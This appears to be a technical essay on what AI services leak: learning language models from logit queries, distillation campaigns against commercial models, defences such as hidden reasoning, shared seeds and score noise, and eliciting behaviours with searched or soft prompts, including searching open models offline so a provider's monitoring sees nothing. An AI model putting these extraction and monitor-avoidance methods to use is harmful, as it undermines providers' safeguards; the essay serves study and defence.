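The majority vote works only if each repetition has its own independent chance of being wrong. With greedy decoding or stored replies, 19 repetitions give no more information than one, and about 100 of the thousand bits come out wrong.

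The observer can get around this by varying the query. They send a random query, then the same query with one position switched between marked and unmarked. The exact answers differ only if the secret has a 1 at that position, and comparing the noisy answers gives the right result 82 percent of the time. With 35 random queries and a thousand variants of each, or about 35,000 queries, majority votes recover the whole secret with over 99 percent probability. This works even if repeating a query always produces the same error, as long as the errors on different queries are independent.

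### Low rank in language models

A neural network can compute a pseudorandom function, so if such functions exist, no efficient method can learn every network, even from chosen queries. Methods that extract small networks do not contradict this, because nobody designed their targets to be hard to learn. A guarantee that an efficient method can learn language models has to rely on some property that real models have.

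Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, propose such a property. They arrange a model's logits in a matrix with a row for every history h, which is the text so far. Each column stands for a continuation f and a possible next token z. The entry is

L(h; f, z) = log P(z | h, f) − average of log P(z′ | h, f) over all tokens z′.

This is the log-probability of z after h and f, minus the average log-probability of all tokens at that point.

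As with the scores for a single token, the rank d is the smallest number of rows whose weighted sums give all the others. For example, if the row for one history is the average of the rows for two others, its logits after any continuation are the average of theirs. In a model of rank d, d numbers summarise everything in the text so far that affects what comes next. This rank covers continuations of any length, so it can be high even when the rank used to find the width of GPT-3.5, which covers only the next token, is low.

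The full matrix is too large to compute, so Golowich and colleagues examined samples with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, keeping the 50 most likely tokens for each continuation. They tested OLMo, Llama, Gemma and Mamba models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. The matrices had only approximately low rank. The i-th largest singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above ½ for most matrices and 0.536 for OLMo 7B.

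If the exponent is above ½, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error for a matrix of any size, but if it is below ½, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix. OLMo 1B had an exponent of 0.374 before training, so training must create the low-rank structure. The trained models' exponents hardly changed as the samples grew, which suggests that they would hold for much larger matrices.

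A fixed rank can still be enormous. With an exponent of 0.536, halving the guaranteed error for an unlimited matrix requires a rank more than 200 million times as large.

Even so, the approximation is good enough to generate text. Golowich and colleagues expressed a prompt as a weighted combination of nonsense prompts made of shuffled tokens, then generated a continuation by combining the model's logits for the nonsense prompts. Over 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. But to find the weights, they had to query the model with the original prompt followed by shuffled continuations.

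### Learning a model from its logits

A model can have low rank and still be hard to learn from the text it writes. Suppose a model writes a thousand random bits and then the parity of a hidden selection of them, with a 10 percent chance of error. It only has to track whether the number of ones among the selected bits so far is odd or even, and Golowich and colleagues show that a rank of 2 is enough. Each text is one random example of noisy parity, so there is no known practical way to find the selection, even from a million texts.

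An observer who can write the thousand bits as a prompt and see the next-token probabilities can easily find the selection. They send a single 1 among 999 zeros. The next bit has a 90 percent probability of being 1 if that position belongs to the selection, and 10 percent if not. A thousand queries, one for each position, reveal the whole selection without noise.

Golowich and colleagues proved in October 2025 that an observer can learn any model of exactly low rank from *logit queries*, in which the observer sends any text and receives the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. In December, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extended the result to models whose matrix has only approximately low rank.

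According to the theorem, building a copy of the model takes a number of queries and computing steps that is polynomial in the rank d, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The copy generates text but does not reproduce the original weights. The probabilities that the copy and the original give to any set of texts differ by at most a polynomial in those three quantities and ε, the average error of the rank-d approximation.

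The algorithm works as follows:

1. For each position in the text, start with a short list of test continuations.
2. Draw many histories from the model and query their logits on the test continuations. Choose a few histories whose rows can be combined, with weights of limited size, to approximate the rest.
3. Draw new texts from the model and use these combinations to predict its logits.
4. Check the predictions against the model's actual logits on further continuations. If one is badly wrong, add that continuation to the list and start again. If all are close, stop.

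Each failure reveals a direction in the d-dimensional space that the test continuations did not cover, so each position can produce only about d failures, up to logarithmic factors. The observer cannot write the whole list of test continuations in advance, because the useful ones are those on which the current copy fails.

Small errors could multiply with every token and make the copy useless for long texts. The algorithm prevents this by calculating the weights for all positions together, with a cap on their size. The finished copy can generate any number of texts without further queries.

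The theorem also implies a weak form of Kushilevitz and Mansour's 1991 result that a learner that chooses its queries can learn yes-or-no functions built from a small number of parities.

### When sampled text is enough

An observer can copy a simpler class of models without seeing any probabilities. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) consider an observer who sends the beginning of a text with each query and receives one sampled continuation. They assume that the matrix of the continuations' probabilities, rather than their logits, has a low rank S. They prove that the observer can then make an accurate copy, and that the queries and computation steps needed grow polynomially with S, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and the desired accuracy.

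This class includes hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves at random between S hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. These models can also contain noisy parity, so the task is feasible only because the observer can choose the beginning of the text.

| | Liu and Moitra | Golowich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What must have low rank | Probabilities of continuations | Logits |
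| What the observer receives | One sampled continuation | Log-probabilities of all next tokens |
| Do real language models fit? | No | Approximately |
| Can random texts replace chosen queries? | Not if noisy parity is hard | Not if noisy parity is hard |

Real language models do not fit Liu and Moitra's assumption because different histories usually lead to continuations that hardly overlap. Given the beginning of an article on tax law, a model assigns almost no probability to the rest of a football report, and vice versa. So the rows for many such histories cannot be combinations of a few others.

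Using logits avoids this difficulty but requires information that sampled text rarely reveals. Suppose two tokens have logits of 40 and 0 after one history, and 40 and 20 after another. The less likely token appears at most about twice in a billion draws, so samples would look the same in both cases. But if the algorithm gives either row a weight of 1/40, the more likely token gets a probability of 73 percent in the first case and 62 percent in the second. The algorithm therefore needs accurate logits even for tokens the model almost never writes. OpenAI and Google list at most the 20 most likely tokens, so the theorem does not directly apply to what their customers see.

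### How far is the theorem from real models?

The theorem is useful only if the average error ε falls at least as fast as 1/d^C as the rank d grows, where C is a sufficiently large constant. For OLMo 2 1B, Golowich and colleagues found that the error fell as about 1/d^0.1 at ranks from 5 to 500. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank 1,024 times as large.

Raising the rank does not solve the problem, because the theorem's guarantee weakens as the rank grows. For example, if the theorem limited the copy's error to d times ε, that limit would grow as about d^0.9 at the measured rate. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption matches the measurements only "up to the exponent". They also used histories and continuations of at most 20 tokens, so the measurements do not show how well the approximation holds for long conversations.

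The demonstration used a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a story-writing model with 8 million parameters. With a rank of 4,000, the copy wrote readable but clumsy text, such as "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house". This shows the approach can transfer some ability to write English from a very small model. Whether it can accurately copy a model thousands of times larger remains untested.

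### Reading answers and choosing questions

The counting bound gives the same limit for an observer who reads a thousand leaked answers and one who obtains a thousand answers to their own questions. But the two may differ greatly in what they can do with those answers. If the secret resembles noisy parity, a million random transcripts leaked from a company may reveal nothing usable, while a customer who chooses a million queries could recover the secret.

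Choosing the questions matters much less for some other secrets. If parity answers are exact, random questions are almost as good as chosen ones. If the secret is the key of a pseudorandom function, neither kind helps in practice. If a leaked transcript contains the full system prompt, anyone can read the prompt there.

The power to choose questions can also go unused for years because nobody knows what to ask. In *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces*, Neeman (2026) studies how to imitate an unknown yes-or-no function with a rule that adds up n weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The copy's error rate may exceed that of the best such rule by at most ε.

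Until November 2026, the fastest known algorithm took n^poly(1/ε) steps, even for observers who could choose every query. It used random examples, and its power of n rose as the margin ε shrank. Neeman's algorithm chooses its queries and takes poly(n) + 2^poly(1/ε) steps, so the power of n stays fixed.

An auditor can choose questions that reveal one property of a model while leaving most of the model unknown. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) use queries that compare people from different groups to measure the largest gap between groups in how often a model gives a positive decision. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate this gap accurately while several models still fitted the answers.

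Ajarra and Basu also prove that choosing a limited set of these comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so a particular model may still be easy to identify.

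## Why can a skill be copied from so few bits?

An observer who already has a similar model needs to learn only how the target differs from it, and that difference can take far fewer bits to describe than the target's weights. In one experiment, text that could carry at most about 5 million bits passed on nearly all of a mathematical skill from a model whose weights take up about 10 billion bits. A query limit that prevents observers from copying the weights can therefore still let them copy a valuable skill.

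### Counting only what is new

Let B stand for everything the observer has before the first query, such as a public model of the same family. The secret's entropy splits into two parts:

H(S) = I(S;B) + H(S|B).

The observer already has I(S;B), so exact recovery requires only n log₂|Y| ≥ H(S|B).

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, trained a model for which H(S|B) is easy to bound. They started from Qwen3-0.6B, a public model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained it further on 7,473 grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. At 16 bits each, the new weights take up about 10 billion bits. Apart from rounding, the public model, the problems, a few settings and a random seed determine these weights. The training used at most 512 tokens of each problem and its solution, or at most 66 million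 bits in all. For someone who knew the public model and the settings, the entropy of the new weights would therefore be less than 1 percent of their size. If that person also guessed that the problems came from GSM8K, a public collection, the entropy would be close to zero.

An observer who wants only a skill may need even fewer bits, because many different sets of weights produce it. Suppose someone without access to the service has a chance q of building a good enough copy. The service's answers can multiply that chance by at most |Y|ⁿ, as with guessing a secret, so near-certain success requires at least log₂(1/q) bits. If q is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, which two tokens can carry. Two tokens would hardly be enough in practice, but the bound does not rule it out. As public models and datasets improve, q rises, so this minimum can fall even if the service does not change.

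### What a list of top scores leaves open

Services that return scores usually show only the K most likely tokens. Nie and colleagues worked out how much this hides at a single position in the text.

Suppose the vocabulary has V tokens and the service returns the logits of the top K. A token with logit z has weight e^z, and its probability is its share of the total weight. The observer can add up the weights of the tokens shown, which gives Z. Each hidden token could weigh anything from zero to e^τ, where τ is the lowest logit shown. The hidden tokens' combined probability therefore lies between zero and

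U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ).

Nie and colleagues prove that U_K is also the largest total-variation distance between any two distributions that fit the answer. Total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The logits fix the ratios among the shown tokens' probabilities, so two candidates can differ only in the hidden tokens' total probability and how it is divided among them. The distance is therefore at most the larger of their two hidden totals, and neither total can exceed U_K. A distribution that gives the hidden tokens no probability and one that gives each of them its maximum are exactly U_K apart.

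Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and the service shows the top two logits, 2 and 0. Those two tokens weigh 7.39 and 1, and the three hidden ones weigh at most 1 each, so U_K is 3/11.39, or 0.26. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, the hidden ones together could weigh almost 12,000 times as much as the two shown, and U_K would exceed 0.999.

Across 3,200 positions in their maths model, Nie and colleagues found an average U_K of 0.908 for the top 20 tokens and 0.809 for the top 100. They also proved that, for the top 20, no estimate of the distribution can guarantee a relative entropy below about 0.78 bits per token, on average.

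These figures apply to services that return raw logits. OpenAI and Google return log-probabilities, which reveal the exact total probability of the hidden tokens, since probabilities add up to one. If the two tokens in the small example have probabilities of 83 and 11 percent, the other three share 6 percent, and no two candidates are more than 0.06 apart. In the maths model, the hidden probability averaged 0.176 for the top 20, so the figure of 0.908 greatly overstates how much those companies' lists hide.

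Knowing the original public model can also narrow the range. If the observer assumes that further training raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the average falls from 0.908 to 0.492. With a limit of 5, it falls to 0.752. But the real changes exceeded even the limit of 5 at 21 percent of positions, so an observer who assumed that limit would sometimes have excluded the true distribution.

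The theorem treats each position separately. But a language model's scores at different positions all lie in the same low-dimensional space, so an observer who combines many answers may be able to narrow the range further.

### Passing on arithmetic

The extra training raised the model's accuracy on test problems from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. Nie and colleagues then used the trained model as a teacher and tried to pass this gain on to students that started as copies of the original public model. The table gives averages over three runs.

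| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Share of the teacher's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, without the teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Wikipedia text, with the teacher's top scores | 15.3% | 28% |
| Wikipedia text, with all the teacher's scores | 10.2% | 15% |
| Maths questions, with the teacher's top scores | 8.8% | 12% |
| Maths questions, with all the teacher's scores | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |

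Training a student on the teacher's top scores for maths questions worked hardly better than training it on Wikipedia text without any teacher. The 28 percent in the second row came from the best of three methods, and the other two recovered about 7 percent each. A student trained on both written solutions and scores matched the teacher, within the variation between runs.

The students in the fourth and fifth rows saw the teacher's predictions only at positions in the questions. They learned how the teacher predicted a problem about apples would continue, but not what it wrote in the solution, where it did the arithmetic. An observer who can repeatedly add the teacher's chosen token to the text and request new scores will obtain whole solutions, so limiting scores protects little if the service also writes text.

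### Why a close match did not transfer the skill

Nie and colleagues report that the student trained on all scores for maths questions closed 99 percent of the gap in relative entropy between the teacher and a student trained without the teacher, yet recovered only 56 percent of the skill. The two figures can differ this much because they measured the gap on Wikipedia text. The student predicted encyclopedia articles almost exactly as the teacher did, which is little evidence of how it would solve a problem.

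A student could also match the teacher closely on the solutions themselves and still be much less skilled. Suppose a solution has 150 tokens, and the student matches the teacher perfectly on all but the five numbers that determine the result. The teacher always gets these right, while the student gets each right 60 percent of the time. The relative entropy averages only 0.025 bits per token, but the student gets all five numbers right just 8 percent of the time.

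The student in the second row did better at maths than the student trained without a teacher, even though it matched the teacher's probabilities on Wikipedia text less closely. In a related run, a student trained with the same method agreed with the teacher's first choice of token 81 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for one trained with a method that matched the overall probabilities more closely. Nie and colleagues tested accuracy with greedy decoding, where only the first choice matters.

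In a similar experiment with short programming tasks, extra training raised the teacher's success rate from 2 to 29 percent. Top scores recovered 46 percent of that gain and full scores 44 percent, a difference well within the variation between runs, while written programs recovered all of it. Nie and colleagues conclude that maths depends more on seeing the intermediate steps. The prompts may also have mattered. Each programming task included a sample test, so the teacher's scores on the prompt were partly predictions about code, while the scores on a maths question involved no worked arithmetic.

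### Five million bits against ten billion

The vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B has 151,936 tokens, so each token carries at most 17.2 bits. If the 2,000 solutions average 150 tokens each, together they carry at most about 5 million bits, roughly 1/1,900 of the size of the weights. At the same average length, the 374 programs that transferred the coding skill would carry less than 1 million bits. The true amounts must be much smaller, because anyone with the public model could predict most of the words.

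The number of bits does not explain which students did best. The student that learned most probably received the fewest bits, but those bits described the skill directly. A full set of scores for one position, at 16 bits each, holds 2.4 million bits, so three positions in a maths question could carry more than all 2,000 solutions. Even if we count only the 1,024 hidden numbers that determine each set, about 315 positions, or a handful of questions, would match the solutions.

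The result may overstate how well the method works, because the student and the teacher started as the same model and were the same size. When Nie and colleagues used a teacher with 1.7 billion parameters and a student with 0.6 billion, top scores no longer improved the student's match to the teacher, and full scores improved it only slightly. They did not test whether written solutions transferred a skill in that setting.

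The original model may also have had part of the skill already. Training on Wikipedia text raised maths accuracy from 4.0 to 7.4 percent without teaching any maths, which suggests that the original model failed some problems for reasons other than weak maths, such as not giving a clear final answer. The 2,000 solutions may therefore have helped partly by showing the student how to present an answer.

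Written answers can nevertheless transfer skills between unrelated models. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions written by a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The student's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.6 to 73.4 percent.

### Distillation from commercial models

Companies have applied the same method on a much larger scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, mainly about coding and using software tools. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

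In September 2026, the US NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in a joint advisory. It names six companies and puts the total at billions of tokens since at least late 2024.

These campaigns were far too small to convey the weights of a leading model. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than 4 percent of the minimum for the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. The accused companies already had capable models, so they needed only what those models lacked.

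How much they gained is hard to establish. The student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains and partly on computing power, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Modern training also has many stages, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer might use another company's model only to produce the first batch of data for a smaller model, which then processes other data, so the original model's contribution is hard to isolate.

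### Why companies hide the reasoning

Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a summer 2026 operation that got OpenAI's models to reproduce their hidden reasoning without breaking encryption or entering a database.

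The parity example from the previous section shows how much intermediate steps can help an observer. No known practical method could find which of a thousand random bits counted towards the noisy parity at the end of each text. Suppose the model also writes the correct running parity after every bit. The running parity changes only where the bit is 1 and the position belongs to the selection, so each text shows whether the positions holding a 1, about half of them, were selected. With 17 texts, an observer could read off the whole selection with more than 99 percent probability. The steps contain more information than the final bit, and they also remove nearly all the computation needed to find the selection.

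Anthropic and OpenAI have both found that a student model learns more from exact reasoning than from summaries. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article, gives Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8 percent. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a similar advantage in coding and defensive security. However, the student trained on summaries in Anthropic's test is still very capable.

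*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this advantage can disappear. Researchers usually test a defence immediately after distillation, but a real distiller can continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. After this training, students trained on data easily available through current interfaces improved as much as students given the full hidden reasoning. The paper concludes that a defence probably fails if an observer can reconstruct the reasoning even approximately.

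Javaheri and colleagues' result fits the idea of conditional information. A problem with a checkable answer gives the student information that does not come from the teacher, so the teacher has to supply less. The result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's test, in which exact reasoning kept its advantage after some reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and a high-level summary may contain less than the approximate reasoning that Javaheri and colleagues have in mind. How long the advantage lasts probably depends on how much further training the distiller can do and how easily a computer can check the answers.

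### What it costs to keep reasoning hidden

Both companies report large reductions in leaked reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new measures have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's internal tests recovered protected reasoning from earlier turns in 54.0 percent of attempts with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

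A success rate of 0.2 percent still means one success per 500 attempts on average, if each attempt has the same independent chance, so services also have to limit attempts. Anthropic lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying, and since September 24, 2026 it has charged for requests that its most accurate filters block, according to 许.

Whether a 99 percent reduction is enough depends on the skill. One percent of the 16 million exchanges is 160,000, which is 80 times as many answers as the maths students needed. But professional software work involves much more than grade-school arithmetic, and Nie and colleagues' experiment cannot show how many examples are needed to copy it.

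Anthropic's measures also affect legitimate customers. Some developers have to update their software, and the filters wrongly block up to one request in a thousand, which the customer still pays for. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. At that volume, the counting bound alone would no longer rule out copying even the weights of a trillion-parameter model, although ordinary text carries much less information than the maximum and some of those tokens were presumably input.

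O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning for a different reason. Customers who run AI agents use the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and without it they may not discover a destructive action until after it has happened. A summary may still help them, but they depend on the company to include the warning signs.

### Changing how the model samples

A service that has to show its reasoning can try to make the text less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) steers the model towards tokens that make a student model trained on them perform worse. This changes the answers for everyone, so ordinary users may get worse text. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, also consider whether a distiller can detect such altered reasoning, because a distiller who detects it can discard it.

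Diao and colleagues control the random numbers and leave the probabilities unchanged. Their system sorts queries into groups by meaning and counts how many queries each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random seed. Each new query from one account gets a new seed, so that account's answers are as varied as usual. But if fifty accounts each send their first query about the same topic, they all get the same seed, and their answers tend to be alike.

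By the chain rule, a duplicate answer adds no information. In the simplest version of the system, all accounts get the same sequence of answers, so a distiller who collects 20,000 answers from each of 50 accounts has a million answers but only 20,000 different ones. The usual bound on the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of independent examples. With these 20,000 answers, the bound would be about seven times as large as with a million independent ones.

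To test the system, Diao and colleagues collected answers to ten wordings of each question and gave queries in the same group a shared seed 70 percent of the time.

| Test and student | Before distillation | Ordinary sampling | Shared seeds | Share of gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
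| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (coding), Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The students kept 56 to 81 percent of what they would otherwise have gained, so the defence slows distillation but does not prevent it. The test also favoured the defence, because much of the data consisted of reworded questions. A distiller who asked about more topics would trigger fewer shared seeds. One who sent all similar questions from a single account would trigger none, though heavy use of one account is easier to detect.

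People with one account are unaffected, since each answer has its normal probabilities and is independent of the others they receive. Researchers who query a service through many accounts would see less variety than the model has, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access.

### Adding noise to the scores

If a service returns scores, it can add random noise to them. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this only for accounts that a detector has flagged, as a milder response than a ban. The company chooses how much accuracy a flagged account should lose, and the method calculates how much noise to add.

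The test used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters that answers multiple-choice exam questions. Three smaller models trained on its scores for 12,042 questions.

| Teacher's accuracy as the observer sees it | 0.5B student | 1.5B student | 3B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 44.1% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| 72.0% (no noise) | 51.1% | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| 68.2% | 48.9% | 61.7% | 67.9% |
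| 61.2% | 48.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| 53.1% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 62.9% |

Mild noise made the answers sent to the flagged account 3.8 points less accurate and did not stop the largest student from learning from them. The noise erased the two larger students' gains only when it had reduced the teacher's accuracy to 53.1 percent, well below those students' accuracy before they sent any queries. At that level of noise, a customer flagged by mistake would be better off with a small public model.

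An observer can also average out the noise by repeating each query. Averaging M answers divides the variance of the noise by M, and Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining them guarantees a smaller error. In a test with image classifiers, noise reduced the student's accuracy from 60.5 to 50.0 percent, and repeating every query 16 times restored it to 60.4 percent. If the service always adds the same noise to the same input, repeating the exact query doesn't help, but the observer can send slightly different inputs instead.

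The method covers answers chosen from a fixed list. Wang and colleagues leave free-form text for later work, because errors could compound if the service added noise at every token. Most distillation from commercial models uses free-form text.

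## Why can the same leakage limit allow very different success in eliciting behaviour?

Eliciting a behaviour requires finding an input that makes the model show it. Leakage limits, which cap what answers can reveal about a secret, do not measure how hard such an input is to find. A better input can cut the number of queries from thousands to a handful while the limit on each answer stays the same.

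### The same channel, 10,000 queries or two

Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, define elicitation as a search. Someone chooses a score U for the model's answers, for instance 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other. If Y is the model's answer to a prompt z, the prompt's expected score is

J(z) = E[U(Y)],

and the task is to find the permitted prompt with the highest J(z). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can try them all. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, point out that getting from a prompt to an answer is much easier than getting from a desired answer back to a prompt.

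Suppose a behaviour appears on average once in 10,000 ordinary queries. An observer sending ordinary queries will need 10,000 on average to elicit it, while one who has an input that works half the time will need two. The service returns the same kind of answer in both cases, so the channel is the same.

In both cases, n answers carry at most n log₂|Y| bits about any secret. For answers of 1,000 tokens, the limit is 16,600 bits per answer, or 166 million bits for 10,000 answers and 33,000 bits for two. The less successful observer's limit is 5,000 times higher. Neither limit constrains how likely an answer is to show the behaviour, because that probability can be anything from 0 to 1 with the same set of possible answers.

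The bound does limit how quickly an observer can learn from answers which input works. Suppose no input has an expected success rate above 1 in 10,000, given what the observer knows. By the "Miracle" theorem, n answers can multiply that rate by at most |Y|ⁿ. Raising it to 1 in 2 requires a factor of 5,000, so the answers must be able to carry at least 12.3 bits, and a single token can carry 16.6. If the service replied only yes or no, the observer would need at least 13 answers, and perhaps thousands if each answer ruled out only one input, as when guessing a PIN.

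Those 12.3 bits do not have to come from the service.

### Where good inputs come from

An observer can learn from earlier answers which inputs come close to eliciting the behaviour and adjust the next one. The counting bound includes all of these answers. The query total also includes the search, so an observer who uses 500 queries to find the better input needs about 502 in total. If somebody else finds the input and posts it on a forum, a reader can start with a one-in-two chance of success on each query. The bound then covers the finder and the reader together only if n includes the finder's answers.

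Someone with a similar open model can search for an input that elicits the behaviour on their own computers and send the service only the result. The bound does not count this work, because the observer's knowledge of the open model is prior knowledge, like the public model that a distiller starts from. The input may fail on the deployed model, but trying it takes only one query. A company that monitors its own traffic would not see the search.

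Gradients count as answers if the service returns them. The bound again excludes gradients that the observer computes from an open model's weights, because the service has not sent them.

A bound that counts the answers used in a search may count them only once, even if they are reused for many goals. Baker and colleagues studied small transformers trained on sequences from simple random processes, such as tosses of a coin with unknown bias. They sampled sequences from each model without a prompt, then used the samples to calculate prompts for several goals, with no further calls to the model. In a check with the coin model, they drew 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols, which can carry at most 10 million bits. In their tests, the method did better than a standard gradient-based search on some tasks and worse on others. It relies on the simple, known form of what these models had learned, so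 it does not carry over directly to a chatbot.

The form of the input affects the highest achievable J(z), although it does not affect the counting bound. Permitting more inputs can raise this maximum but never lower it. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt, so the best soft prompt of a given length is at least as good as the best text prompt of that length.

### How many vectors does a behaviour take?

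Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses this freedom to measure how far a model is from a behaviour. The method keeps the model's weights fixed and optimises n input vectors until the model performs a task as well as possible. The *conditional distance* is the smallest number of vectors that brings the loss L down to a chosen threshold T:

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T },

where M is the model and D the task. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is easily accessible. If no number is enough, it may be out of reach of any input.

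Few tasks have an obvious threshold, so Nordby mainly looks for the point where another vector no longer helps noticeably. (The printed formula for this subtracts the two losses in the wrong order, so any improvement at all would satisfy it.)

The tests used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The table gives the loss of the 160-million-parameter model on data that Nordby had not used to optimise the vectors. A loss of zero means perfect prediction, and assigning equal probability to each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8.

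| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Repeat one fixed token | 23.5 | 0.18 | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a fixed string of nine tokens | 16.3 | 4.04 | 1.92 | 0.37 | 0.004 |
| Predict the token eight places ahead | 22.1 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.41 | 8.51 |
| Find a path across a small grid | 3.80 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
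| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

No soft prompt improved the prediction of ordinary text, which Pythia's training had already optimised. Nordby sees no sign in this that the models were performing below their ability. Repetition was easy to elicit, especially in larger models. With one vector, the loss for a single token was 1.81 in the smallest model and 0.16 in the largest. Chess was much harder to elicit. The 160-million-parameter model was still improving slightly at 1,024 vectors, where its loss was 0.91, but it still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby concludes that it probably had no real chess ability, only components that the vectors could repurpose.

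A large fall in loss can therefore be weak evidence that the vectors elicited the behaviour. When the task was to predict eight places ahead, 64 vectors cut the loss from 22.1 to 8.5, but 8.5 is not far below the loss from guessing all tokens with equal probability. Nordby saw no pattern in the sample outputs and suspects that the vectors just pushed the model towards common tokens.

TinyLlama's chat version provided a more practical test. Chat training had made it slightly worse than the original model at predicting web text, with a loss of 2.334 against 2.310. With 64 vectors, its loss fell to 2.294, close to the original's 2.285 with 64 vectors. Nordby takes this as further evidence that such training is often shallow and that inputs alone can largely undo it.

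The measured distances are upper limits. If a prompt of 16 vectors works, then 16 are enough, but failing to find a working prompt of a given length does not prove that a longer one is needed. Nordby had one graphics card and could not finish optimising most of the prompts, which probably explains why 64 vectors did worse than 16 on the grid task.

Optimising a soft prompt this way also requires the model's weights, so developers and auditors they give access to can do it, but output-only observers can't. A small distance in vector space also doesn't guarantee that a short text exists with the same effect. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. The resulting texts kept 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance on average, though a better translator might keep more.

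### Can the prompt supply the answer itself?

Vector inputs have brought out suppressed behaviour more efficiently than text, but such powerful inputs can also contain what an auditor hopes to find in the model. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this makes these inputs unreliable for auditing unlearning.

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model without rebuilding it from scratch. An auditor might check whether the unlearning worked by counting how many vectors it takes to make the model produce the removed text. Chen and colleagues did this with TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. They compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after training on TOFU, and after each of seven unlearning methods.

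| Model | Vectors needed, Llama 2 | Vectors needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then unlearned (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. This doesn't show that unlearning had failed, because the auditor could get the text out of the untouched models just as easily, and they had never seen the invented authors.

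Chen and colleagues then chose strings of random characters, which no model could know. One vector could make a model print 150 of these characters, and ten vectors could make it print more than 400. (One passage of the paper calls them tokens, but the experiment used characters.) They had to restart some searches, and they stopped at ten vectors because they lacked the computing power for more, so the true maximum may be much higher.

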